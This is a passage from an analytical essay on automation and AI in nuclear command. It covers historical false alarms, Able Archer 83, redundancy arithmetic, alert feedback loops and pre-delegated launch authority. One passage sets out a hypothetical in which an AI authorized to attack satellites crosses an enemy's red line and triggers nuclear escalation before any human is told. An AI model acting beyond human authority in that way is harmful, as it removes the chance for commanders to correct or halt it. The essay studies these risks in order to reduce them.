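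The June 1980 false alarm is the clearest example of command posts learning something together that none could have learned alone. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more. Its officers phoned NORAD, where the screens were clear because the faulty chip was in the equipment that sent messages out, and NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages. The Pentagon's display later showed missiles too, but in different numbers. Hart and Goldwater report that the officers gave three reasons for deciding within minutes that the data were false: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers made no sense as an attack, and the posts were seeing different things, which they could discover only by talking to each other.

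Messages between posts can also lose information. In October 1979, one of three West Coast radars mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the radar had indicated a launch "with high confidence". The data were uncertain, but anyone at the White House who had to act would have had little to go on besides that phrase.

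These cases support the third premise. In 1979, SAC and the Pentagon noticed the error quickly because they had separate lines to the sensors. Without those lines, the automation profile would have stayed the same, but both would have had to rely on NORAD. This support is limited because NORAD's staff found the contradictions themselves about a minute into the alarm and might have corrected the error without help.

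Lin uses the same 1979 alarm as a warning about AI, arguing that a system combining the data from all the early warning sensors would almost certainly have taken the test scenario for a real attack. A realistic training tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so only someone who can look beyond the data can tell that it is false. The argument is convincing for a machine that receives its data after the point where the test scenario came in. A machine with its own line to the satellites and radars might have noticed, as the officers did, that they were reporting nothing. Lin's argument therefore applies most strongly to a state that has one machine combine all the data and then lets the posts' separate lines to the sensors lapse because the combined picture seems good enough.

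### How much depended on Petrov

The false alarm of 26 September 1983 looks like a counterexample, because in most retellings one man, Stanislav Petrov, prevented a war. The satellite system at his post reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov judged it a malfunction because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

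At least three higher levels stood between Petrov's centre and a launch: the command of the early-warning army, the command of the Air Defence Forces, and the General Staff, which would have consulted the political leaders. Somebody at one of these levels would probably have recognized the alarm as false. If nobody had, the most drastic step would probably have been a preliminary command, which, according to Chatham House, would have unlocked the chain of command so that it was ready to pass on a launch order. The Soviet system would then have waited for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching any missiles.

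But the higher levels also depended on Petrov. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, write that an alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff's headquarters. The original version of their article said only that this may have happened, and that officers there were calling Petrov for information. If he had told them the attack was real, they might have counted the satellite report and his confirmation as two pieces of evidence, although he had little to go on except the satellites. Ground radars could have provided separate evidence, but only some minutes later, when real missiles would have come into view.

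Petrov was therefore probably not the last barrier to nuclear war, but he greatly influenced what the people above him believed. The outcome depended on his judgment, on how many others would check it, and on whether they had anything else to check it against.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

In engineering, redundancy means having extra parts or checks that can do the job if one fails. Its value depends on whether the parts or checks fail independently. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

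Suppose three reviewers examine a false report of an attack, and the report goes further only if all three fail to notice that it is false. Each of them misses a false report 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that they all miss it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or once in 1,000. Now suppose that all three read the same machine-written summary, which misleads everyone in 20% of cases. In the other 80%, they make their own mistakes independently, as before. The chance that they all miss the false report is now

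0.20 + (0.80 × 0.001) = 0.2008

or about 20%, which is 200 times higher. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single fault defeats several checks that people thought were independent. A fourth reviewer who read the same summary would make almost no difference.

| How often the shared summary misleads everyone | How often all three reviewers miss the false report |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.1% |
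| 1% of cases | 1.1% |
| 5% of cases | 5.1% |
| 20% of cases | 20.1% |

In this example, the readers' own mistakes would be the bigger problem only if the summary misled them in fewer than one case in 1,000. Nobody has measured how often any such summary misleads its readers, and a good one might well expose false alarms that people would miss.

Adding independent reviewers also makes it more likely that a true warning will be stopped. Suppose each of the three wrongly rejects 5% of true warnings, and any one of them can stop a report. Together they would stop about 14% of true warnings. A state that fears a surprise attack will not want many people with that power. Hart and Goldwater had a similar worry about June 1980, when there was some confusion even after the officers knew the data were false. They asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had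 come just before it.

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why extra checks can even cause accidents. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Small faults in a complex system combine in ways nobody foresaw, and when the system is also tightly coupled, events follow each other so fast that people have little time to step in. Every backup adds parts, which creates more ways for faults to combine.

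Sagan applied this theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and the June 1980 alarm fits it closely. NORAD constantly sent test messages to show the other posts that their lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip changed some of the zeros to 2s, so a safety check produced the false warning. Three days later, engineers trying to find the fault ran the computers in the same configuration and set off a second false alarm.

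According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan saw the false warnings as symptoms of deeper design problems and criticized officials for blaming a 46-cent chip or a person with the wrong tape. He argued that the alarms could have turned out worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The 1979 alarm supports his view. Before it happened, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but did not get one because of a lack of funds. Afterwards, the government spent $16 million on a separate test facility, according to congressional auditors in the GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

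Brown drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. He told Carter that the system had corrected its errors before they could spread, and that people had been able to overrule the computers. This is a fair description of what happened, but a few successes are weak evidence of how reliable the system is. A system that missed one serious false alarm in ten would still have about a 66% chance of catching four in a row.

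Organizations can also protect independence by deciding who reports to whom. Hart and Goldwater considered whether SAC, which would have carried out much of any retaliation, should also take over missile warning. They recommended that one command continue to judge whether an attack was under way and another manage the response. Everyone they asked agreed, although there had been little formal study.

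### Where the system ends

A common-cause failure is easier to prevent if people know what the posts have in common. Shanahan worries about AI that nobody counts as part of nuclear command, including programs that recognize objects in surveillance images, and language models that help staff define a problem or analyse a mission. Their results can end up in the assessments leaders rely on in a nuclear crisis, and the leaders may not know that AI contributed to them.

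Suppose an army's image-recognition program wrongly reports that a rival's missile launchers have left their bases. An intelligence analyst includes this in a written report. The warning commander reads it as background, the head of state's advisers hear it in a briefing, and all of them become more willing to believe an ambiguous radar track. When they talk on the emergency call, each seems to confirm what the others think. None of them has used an AI system, so someone applying the four-stage model would still write their profile as 7-5-3-2.

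Human analysts also make mistakes that reach leaders unrecognized, and Shanahan accepts that some of the effects might not differ much from those before AI. But many offices can use the same program, and may then make the same mistake at once. Shanahan also expects errors to spread between connected AI systems when people supervise them too little.

It is therefore unclear where "the system" ends, and the four-stage model cannot settle this, because an analyst must define the system before assigning any levels. The 1979 alarm began in software testing, which a diagram of the launch decision would probably have left out. Including every influence would make the analysis impossible, and Shanahan acknowledges that no current model or simulation can capture the whole enterprise in a real crisis. Shanahan also makes a more practical proposal, that US leaders require staff to disclose whether they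 used generative AI in any assessment that supports the development of nuclear options. Disclosure would not remove an error shared by two reports, but an adviser would know which sources to compare before treating the reports as independent.

### People who can refuse

People in a chain of command can also refuse an order. Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that armed forces depend on obedience but leave a little room for independent judgment. Soldiers can question an order that does not fit what they see, delay a reckless one, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. A bad order from the top therefore does not automatically spread to everyone below.

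Machines that carry out every order would remove this protection. Torges describes drones that follow a crewed aircraft and do the work of human pilots who might have hesitated. A lead drone could direct the others, and another machine could direct several such groups, until one person commanded an entirely automated force. The top would then be a single point of failure, where a hacker, a coup plotter or a fault could misdirect the whole force. The risk grows well before that point, because each person removed leaves an attacker fewer people to deceive or corrupt.

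In the imaginary state, a machine that launched missiles whenever it received a valid code would raise the automation level of action implementation from 2 to perhaps 7. The model's primary criteria concern the remaining operators, so they don't account for the lost chance that a crew would refuse to launch. The secondary criterion of risk could include that loss, but only if the designer knew how often crews would refuse a bad order.

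That chance may be small, because nuclear forces do not encourage crews to ask whether an authentic order is wise. In 1973 the US Air Force took Major Harold Hering off missile training after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Torges treats nuclear command as a source of safeguards that other forces could copy, such as strong authentication, limits on how much of the force one post can control, and a requirement that more than one person commit it. Torges expects commanders to welcome the first two, which protect their control, and to resist the third, which constrains them.

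Replacing people may also make it harder for those who remain to work around a failure, as Hutchins's navigators did. Cooke describes an experiment in which teams of three operated a simulated drone, with one member of each team an accomplice of the researchers posing as an AI. The two real participants gave each other the missing information when a display failed, but when the supposed AI failed, they kept repeating their requests, and many gave up and went on to the next target. Some thought the mistake must be their own, because they were new to the task and assumed the AI knew better.

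### A profile for each post

The best way to repair the model is to give every post its own profile. Each post takes in information, interprets it, makes a choice and acts on it, even if the action is only a telephone call. For example, the warning centre chooses whether to report an attack, and the launch crews choose whether to accept an order as valid. The profiles for the imaginary state might look like this, though the numbers are again only illustrative.

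| Post | Information acquisition | Information analysis | Decision selection | Action implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning centre | 7 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Senior advisers | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Head of state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Launch crews | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

This gives the head of state a 1 for decision selection instead of a share in the advisers' 3. If one post got a new tool, an analyst could see where the change was. The primary criteria would also make sense again, because each row describes real people whose workload and skills researchers could measure, at least in the warning centre and among launch crews.

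The table still doesn't show how the rows are connected. The head of state's rating of 1 is accurate for the room where the decision is made, but software removed most of the options before the advisers presented them. The table also cannot show that the advisers know only what the warning centre has told them.

Two states could have the same four rows but very different risks. Advisers in the first state might have staff who can check the sensor data through separate lines, while everyone in the second relies on the warning centre's summary. If three reviewers in each state behaved as in the earlier calculation, all three would miss a false report in 0.1% of cases in the first state and about 20% in the second. The third premise therefore holds even for the repaired model.

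The 2000 model can reasonably be defended as a guide to designing a person's tools, with the design of the organization left as a separate task. Its profiles would still be a useful inventory of who uses which machine. An analyst could add a list of the sensors, software, suppliers and messages that the posts share. That list would matter more than the levels of automation for judging the risk of a common-cause failure, and methods such as STPA, a form of hazard analysis, begin with the connections between the parts of a system.

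Testing the posts one at a time would not reveal the dependence either. In the example with the shared summary, each reviewer would miss 28% of false reports: the 20% in which the summary misleads everyone, plus a tenth of the remaining 80%. Officials who tested the three separately and multiplied the results would expect all of them to miss a false report about 2.2% of the time, roughly a ninth of the true figure. They would have to run exercises that gave all three reviewers the same summaries of false reports, and count how often nobody objected, to find the true figure.

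## A fixed sequence or a set of feedback loops

A profile, whether for a whole state or for one post, traces a warning in one direction, from the sensors to the launch crews. Information in nuclear command also travels the other way. If a government moves its bombers, for example, sensors on both sides detect the move, and the next assessment starts from that new data. This is a feedback loop, in which the result of an action becomes an input to later judgments.

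Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens acknowledged in their 2000 paper that the four stages greatly simplify human thought, that the stages of most tasks depend on one another and overlap in time, and that they can also be seen as cycles of perception and action. They kept the sequence because they wanted a practical starting point for designers, not a theory of the mind. The fact that nuclear command runs in cycles is therefore not by itself an objection to the model.

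The concession need not weaken the model much. An analyst can divide a cycle into passes, each of which runs from acquisition to action and leaves a new situation for the next. In *Human automation interaction research* (2013), Richard Jagacinski similarly describes control tasks as a series of decisions, where the effects of each decision set the context for the next. If machines do the same share of the work on every pass, 7-5-3-2 describes each pass correctly.

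The profile doesn't show how much one pass through the four stages changes the next. This matters less for a driver, who sees the effect of each turn of the wheel almost at once and can correct it. In nuclear command, the effect of a decision may not be visible until another government has reacted to it.

### Three loops that the sequence leaves out

The smallest loop is inside a single post, where analysts' expectations influence what they look for and therefore what they find. An officer who suspects an attack will call up different displays and ask the sensor sites different questions, so acquisition can follow analysis as well as precede it.

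A machine's wording can affect this loop. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, imagine an algorithm that detects signs of a missile being fuelled. If it reports "fueling", an analyst may look for more information. If it reports "preparing to launch", the report already contains a conclusion, which may be wrong. The four-stage model can represent the second wording as automating more of the analysis, but not the possibility that it also stops the analyst from looking further.

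A larger loop runs through a whole organization. When a state raises its alert, it moves aircraft, calls in crews and turns more sensors toward the enemy, all of which produces more reports. In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* (1988), the political scientist Paul Bracken warned that a warning system in a crisis might face many threatening events at once and could not distinguish those caused by the alert.

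Bracken's main example is the night of 5 November 1956, when Britain and France were attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal and Soviet troops were putting down an uprising in Hungary. The US military command in Europe heard that unidentified jets were over Turkey and that the Turkish air force had gone on alert in response. Other reports described 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. General Andrew Goodpaster, an aide to President Eisenhower, reportedly feared these events might set off NATO's war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

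The reported jets were swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on an exercise planned long before. Each report was wrong or harmless for its own reason, but together they seemed to be parts of one attack. Turkey had gone on alert because of the swans, but the Americans received the alert as another alarming report. This was a small example of the organizational loop, although the Americans' fears came mostly from coincidence.

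The third loop runs between adversaries, because each side treats the other's precautions as warning signs. Bracken argued that American and Soviet forces had in some respects become a single system, since each side's sensors detected the other's alerts almost immediately and reported them to commanders. The commanders might not know what an alert meant, but they could not safely ignore it.

This loop can also calm a situation. In April 1978, two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the US East Coast, where they could have attacked Washington and several bomber bases with very little warning. The US Navy tracked them by sound. The Air Force raised the alert level at several bomber bases and later moved aircraft elsewhere, partly to show Moscow that it had noticed the submarines. Soviet sensors apparently detected the moves, and the submarines soon returned to their usual patrol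 areas.

Bracken thought such small precautions were fairly safe in peacetime, when each side could see that most of the other's forces were inactive. He worried more about a high alert in a crisis, which removes many ordinary checks and makes each precaution look like preparation for an attack. In 1914, the armies of Europe mobilized in response to one another, and political leaders could not reverse the process.

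Leaders may also raise an alert because they want the enemy to see it. Sagan and Suri's *The Madman Nuclear Alert* describes how President Nixon ordered a nuclear alert in October 1969 to convince Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever was necessary to end the Vietnam War. Such a signal is dangerous because it works only if the other side notices it and takes it seriously.

How strongly a state reacts depends partly on how long it expects its command system to survive. In *Strategic Command and Control* (1985), Bruce Blair argued that American strategists had concentrated on protecting weapons and paid too little attention to the vulnerability of the network that would warn of an attack and coordinate the response. If leaders expect to lose that network in the first minutes of a war, they have reason to act on weaker evidence.

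The historical record gives some reason to doubt the danger of a runaway alert. Bracken's case for it rests largely on a comparison with 1914, and the superpowers got through the Cold War without one. Dan Reiter, in a 1995 article that Horowitz and colleagues cite, argued that preemptive wars almost never happen. But few of the wars in any such record involved nuclear weapons on short alert, so a low historical rate is only weakly reassuring.

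### Able Archer 83

Able Archer 83, a November 1983 exercise in which NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons, is the best-documented case for examining these loops. The State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021) collects later accounts by the people involved and the disputes among intelligence agencies. It includes a 1989 memo by Leonard Perroots, who was intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe during the exercise.

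In 1981, the KGB started RYaN, a worldwide programme to find signs that the United States was planning a surprise nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later said that his station ignored the instructions until it realised Moscow was serious. In the summer of 1983, the station sent some reports that he thought might have added to the alarm. Headquarters had asked for evidence because it feared an attack, and the reports it received reinforced that fear. According to Gordievsky, KGB officers in Moscow had already decided by March that Able Archer would be excellent cover for an attack.

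Soviet radio intercept units had covered a larger series of NATO exercises that autumn, and they stayed in the field afterwards, so Moscow could keep listening closely as NATO began to practise for nuclear war. On the evening of 2 November, the day before Able Archer began by Perroots's account, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and have it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If the order applied to every regiment there, it covered at least 108 aircraft.

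Perroots read about the alert on the morning of 5 November. One Soviet squadron had asked to fly without its radar-jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight problem, which suggested to his analysts that it was loading weapons it had never carried. General Billy Minter, who commanded US Air Forces in Europe and could raise their alert on his own authority, asked whether he should do so. Perroots advised him to wait because there was too little evidence. The Soviet aircraft returned to normal several days later.

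Perroots later learned of a December 1983 report that another Soviet air command had also gone on alert and that its preparations included the immediate use of nuclear weapons. He also learned that Soviet air units facing central Europe had secretly stopped flying. American analysts, who expected peacetime routine, had missed this for about a week because a weekend and a Soviet holiday seemed to explain the lack of flights. Perroots admitted that he did not know what he would have advised if he had seen all of this at the time.

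Analysts still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. A CIA analysis from December 1983, described by the National Security Archive, concluded that Moscow was exaggerating the danger of war and did not expect a confrontation soon. A US intelligence estimate from May 1984 noted that only selected air units had gone on alert, which would be unusual in preparing for a nuclear attack. Others thought that the alarm served a domestic political purpose, or that Moscow wanted the West to notice it.

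The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, reviewed the evidence in 1990 and took the fear much more seriously. As the National Security Archive recounts in *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021), the board concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It praised Perroots's decision but noted that he had acted on instinct, without guidance. The State Department's historians consider the question unresolved.

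The sceptics may be right about the leaders' beliefs, but part of the feedback loop existed regardless. The Soviet aircraft were armed, and Minter could have responded with an alert of his own. It is uncertain what Moscow would have done next. Gordievsky reported that its analysts expected an attack to come from a NATO alert stage called State Orange, which the exercise was already simulating.

This episode would hardly appear in a profile of the launch decision, because no head of state had to choose an option and no launch crew received an order. The important choice was whether to raise the readiness of American aircraft, and an air force general made it on the advice of an intelligence officer.

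### A model of two states on alert

A simple model shows why the strength of each side's reaction matters so much. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let A and B be the alert levels of two states, measured as the increase above normal peacetime readiness. Each depends partly on outside shocks, such as a false alarm or a political crisis, and partly on the other state's alert:

A = a + gB

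B = b + hA

Here a and b are the shocks, and g and h say how strongly each state reacts. If g is 0.8, state A raises its alert by 0.8 for every unit that it sees in state B. Putting the second equation into the first gives

A = a + g(b + hA)

and collecting the terms with A on one side gives

A = (a + gb) / (1 − gh)

This answer holds while gh is below 1. If gh is 1 or more, a shock makes the alerts rise with every exchange until something outside the equations stops them, such as an attack or a decision by leaders to step back.

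Suppose state A suffers a shock of 1 and state B suffers none. The table shows where their alert levels settle if both react equally strongly.

| Strength of each state's reaction (g and h) | Final alert of state A | Final alert of state B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 9.7 |

A seemingly small increase in the reactions, from 0.8 to 0.95, makes the final alert almost four times higher. The difference is hard to see at first, because after the states have reacted to each other twice, state A's alert is 2.0 in the milder case and 2.7 in the more dangerous one. An official watching the early stages would have little idea which case was under way.

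Either state can weaken the feedback loop on its own, because the final alert levels depend on the product of the two states' reactions. If state A cuts its reaction from 0.95 to 0.5 and state B stays at 0.95, state A's final alert level falls from 10.3 to 1.9. Perroots in effect advised setting g to zero for a few days.

The economist Thomas Schelling developed a more elaborate version of this idea in 1958. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* describes how two states that would both prefer peace may become more likely to attack because each fears what the other fears. Schelling first tried a game in which each side chose whether to attack. According to *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019), a history of Schelling's model, this game failed to produce the gradual escalation he had in mind because the players either both attacked or both held back.

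Schelling therefore wrote a second model, based on warning systems. A more sensitive system is better at detecting real attacks but more likely to cause a mistaken one. Each state adjusts its chance of a mistaken attack in response to the other's. Schelling found that the two chances stabilize only if the product of the two reactions is less than 1. The multiplier, which shows how much the loop enlarges a change, has 1 minus that product in its denominator. The two equations above have the same structure but describe alert levels instead of probabilities.

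Wilson traces the mathematics to Schelling's training in Keynesian economics, where similar equations show how a change in spending spreads through an economy. Wilson argues that Schelling brought the idea of stability from economics, and that other strategists then used it to justify policies they already favoured. Wilson's argument is a useful warning that any model of this type can show what stability would require, but not whether two real states meet the requirement.

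The simple equations also assume that reactions stay the same at every level of alert. If Bracken was right that forces become more tightly linked as alerts rise, g and h would rise too. A pair of states might then calm down after a small incident, as in 1978, and still lose control in a serious crisis. The equations also let alerts fall as easily as they rise, whereas the mobilizations of 1914 were hard to reverse.

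No automation profile contains g or h. Two states could both have the profile 7-5-3-2 even if one has standing orders to disperse its bombers whenever its rival does and the other waits for more evidence. If automation has no effect on how strongly a state reacts, a defender of the four-stage model could fairly say that such differences are matters of policy, outside the scope of a guide to automation. But if it does have an effect, a designer who changes the level of automation also changes g, and the model has no place to record that change.

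### What AI could change

The most obvious change is speed. In the model with reactions of 0.95, state A's alert needs 22 rounds of reaction and reply to get 90% of the way to its final level. That takes five and a half days if each round lasts six hours, but less than four hours if each lasts ten minutes. The final level is the same in both cases, but the faster one leaves far less time for a leader to telephone the other side or for an officer to suggest waiting.

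Delay can help in a crisis. The report on the Soviet alert took more than two days to reach Perroots, and the more alarming one did not exist until December. Faster processing would probably have given Minter more frightening evidence during the exercise. Intelligence officials still considered these delays a failure, with good reason, because the same system might have been just as slow to report a real attack.

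AI could also make reactions stronger. Lin notes that nuclear-armed submarines can survive a first strike because they are hard to find, and that AI combined with better sensors might make them easier to locate. Leaders who feared losing their submarines would have more reason to respond to every sign of danger. Horowitz and colleagues also expect states that doubt their ability to retaliate to be more willing to accept risky automated systems. Their rivals may then feel less secure, creating another feedback loop that could run for years before any crisis.

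A machine outside nuclear command can set off a nuclear feedback loop. Lin imagines an AI authorized to launch non-nuclear attacks on satellites that track targets for conventional weapons. If those satellites also support the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy could see the attack as a strategic threat. It might then raise its nuclear alert, giving the attacking state a real warning to assess. Horowitz and colleagues define inadvertent escalation as a deliberate act that crosses an enemy's red line without the attacker knowing it. In Lin's scenario, a machine could do this before anyone in the nuclear chain of command had received a report.

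The first state's nuclear profile would still be 7-5-3-2. An analyst could write a separate profile for the anti-satellite system, with high levels for decision selection and action implementation, and this would correctly show that the system is dangerous. But the nuclear risk depends on whether the satellites also serve nuclear forces, and the system's levels would be the same either way.

The Pentagon's current priorities make such indirect routes more pressing than AI in the launch decision itself. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, although work continues on uses such as the cybersecurity of NC3. The department is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work, and it has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for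 operations in Iran.

### Whether better warning would calm the loop

There is also a good case that AI could make these loops safer. Depp and Scharre argue that better early warning and forces more certain to survive a first strike would strengthen deterrence and reduce nuclear risk. Horowitz and colleagues think well-designed automation could prevent accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis.

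In the two-equation model, better warning could make shocks smaller by reducing false alarms. Halving the shock to state A would halve its final alert, from 10.3 to 5.1. If warning systems could also distinguish a defensive precaution from preparation for an attack, both states could react less strongly. Reducing both reactions from 0.95 to 0.8 would lower state A's final alert from 10.3 to 2.8, even with the original shock unchanged.

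Whether a new system has these effects depends on how it improves on the old one. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling pointed out that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. More money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but without them, guarding against one more strictly usually makes the other more common. An AI that was better at telling planes from seagulls would dampen the feedback loop, while one that its operators had only set to miss fewer planes would produce more false alarms.

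Wider sensor coverage can also mislead headquarters. Bracken expected that as sensors covered more places and kinds of activity, they would pick up more unrelated events at the same time, and headquarters would be tempted to connect them, as in 1956. Software that searches for patterns across thousands of reports might show that such events are coincidental, or it might wrongly link them as parts of a plan.

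Able Archer suggests that the type of information matters as much as the amount. Knowing more about what Soviet aircraft were doing would have made the situation look worse to the Americans, and might have led them to raise their own alert. Knowing that Soviet leaders might fear a surprise attack would have given them a strong reason not to. Gordievsky's reports later provided some evidence of that fear, although he knew nothing about the air alert. AI is likely to be more useful for counting armed aircraft than for learning what a foreign leader fears, because photographs and radio signals are plentiful, while reliable evidence of private fears is rare. If so, better warning could at first strengthen the feedback loop.

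Faster analysis does not guarantee more time for a decision either. If software cut the assessment of a missile warning from eight minutes to two, a head of state could use the six minutes saved to call the other government or wait for a second sensor. But military planners could instead set an earlier deadline for the decision, so that more missiles would leave before the enemy's arrived. The level of automation for analysis would be the same in both cases, and the difference would come from the orders and plans the government had written before the crisis.

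## Decisions made in advance: pre-delegation and automatic conditions

A government can settle much of a nuclear decision in orders and plans written years before any sensor detects an attack. The four-stage model puts decision selection after analysis, but a government that expects to have only minutes to decide, or fears that its leaders will die in the first strike, may choose its response before there is an attack to analyze.

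Four arrangements of this type are easy to confuse. They differ in how much they leave to the person on duty.

| Arrangement | What someone settles in advance | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared war plan | The targets, weapons and timing of each option | Whether to strike, and with which option |
| Pre-delegated authority | Who may act without the leader, and in what circumstances | Whether those circumstances have arisen, and whether to use the authority |
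| Sealed instructions | The order itself, unknown to the person who will receive it | Whether it is time to open them, and whether to obey |
| Automatic condition | The facts that trigger a launch | Nothing, unless the design includes a crew |

### American plans and permissions

The first US plan to combine all the armed services' nuclear strikes, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, took effect in 1961. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed President Kennedy on it that September, and Scott Sagan later published the declassified text. Its 14 options differed mainly in how many bombers and missiles would have had time to get ready. Lemnitzer told Kennedy that the plan was designed to be carried out as a whole, and warned that too many options would cause confusion. Only the president could order the strike, but planners had already decided nearly everything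 about it. Later administrations asked for smaller options to give the president more choice.

Pre-delegation lets a subordinate decide whether to use nuclear weapons at all. President Eisenhower began granting this authority in the mid-1950s, at first for the air defence of the United States (Burr 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). The National Security Archive describes permission to use nuclear weapons against incoming bombers as almost automatic, but finds that presidents took more care to prevent impulsive use in other circumstances.

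In May 1957 Eisenhower approved a broader authorization for emergencies in which commanders could not reach him. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, on the website The President and the Bomb, summarizes an earlier draft. That draft limited any strike to the necessary military targets and the necessary size and number of weapons, and it required the commander to report the strike to the president immediately.

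Officials then took about three years to turn the authorization into detailed instructions. At a meeting in June 1958, Eisenhower objected that giving authority to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out". Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that nobody else had seen them. Eisenhower kept tightening the wording so that no one could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation".

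The final version listed the attacks that could justify a nuclear response, including a submarine firing missiles at the United States, a nuclear attack on US territory, and a major assault on an area that large US forces occupied abroad. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could communicate with the president or a successor. But for forces overseas, the instructions did not clearly separate nuclear from conventional attacks. Burr concludes that the US commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war if Soviet tanks and infantry had invaded West Germany.

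The instructions to individual commanders added checks. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, parts of which are still secret, required the head of Strategic Air Command to establish, through procedures the president had approved, that a nuclear attack on the United States had really taken place and that the Joint Chiefs could not be contacted. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also required the Atlantic commander to warn bomber and other manned retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before they reached their targets, which is impossible with a ballistic missile.

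Eisenhower's commanders therefore kept a large part of the decision. They had to judge whether an assault was major, whether the report of it was true and whether the president was unreachable, and they could still choose not to act.

### Britain's letters of last resort

A new British prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines. Each submarine carries its letter in a safe inside another safe. The commander may open it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government and that neither the prime minister nor a chosen deputy can give orders. The historian Peter Hennessy, who has interviewed many of the officials involved, reports that one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

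Officials destroy the letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office, so no archive holds their text. According to published accounts, the usual choices are to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use the commander's own judgment, or to join the forces of an ally such as the United States or Australia.

A letter of last resort differs from Eisenhower's instructions because the commander doesn't know the order until it applies. In most versions, the prime minister has decided whether to retaliate, perhaps years earlier, and the commander has only to determine whether Britain still has a government. A letter that lets the commander decide whether to retaliate is closer to pre-delegation.

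### Perimeter and its crew

The Soviet Union built the best-known system that acted on a preset condition, Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes it as semiautonomous. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was no link, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a junior official in a protected bunker.

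Former Soviet officers disagree about whether the system needed that official. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on it, told the journalist David Hoffman that designers had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. He said a small crew in the bunker would launch rockets that would fly over the country and radio the launch order to the remaining missiles. But in interviews after the Cold War, at least one former senior officer of the missile forces appeared to describe a system that needed no crew.

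Even if there was a crew, it's unclear how much choice its members had. Yarynich thought an officer in the bunker might well refuse, because destroying the other half of the world would achieve nothing. But a crew trained to treat the signal as an order might never have considered refusing.

Perimeter spread the decision to retaliate over a long period. Designers chose the conditions in peacetime, leaders would have switched the system on in a crisis, and the crew, if there was one, would have acted after the leaders were dead. Yarynich defended the system as a way to slow leaders down, since leaders who knew that retaliation would follow in any case would have less reason to launch on warning and could wait to see whether the warning was false.

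### North Korea's automatic clause

Under a published North Korean law from September 2022, Kim Jong Un keeps sole authority over nuclear weapons, but a strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* notes that no earlier North Korean law had contained such a clause, and that the strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance". The clause is apparently meant to deter South Korea and the United States from trying to kill Kim at the start of a war.

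The word "automatically" may not refer to a machine. The law also creates a command organization, whose members Kim appoints, to assist him from the decision to its execution. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), published by the North Korea analysis website 38 North, infers from this that people remain involved. It says the plan is probably an order to fire the available weapons from chosen sites at chosen targets, without review by the surviving leaders. *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, published by APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific policy experts, expects the organization's role to be nominal and warns that the clause makes nuclear use by accident or miscalculation more likely.

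Article 89 of North Korea's 2026 constitution gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and allows him to delegate authority over their use to the command organization. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) treats this as the country's first mention of nuclear delegation. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) considers it highly probable that Article 89 only makes public an arrangement that has existed for years, and traces it to the 2022 law. This is hard to reconcile with 38 North's earlier analysis, which found nothing in the law to suggest that Kim meant to delegate launch authority.

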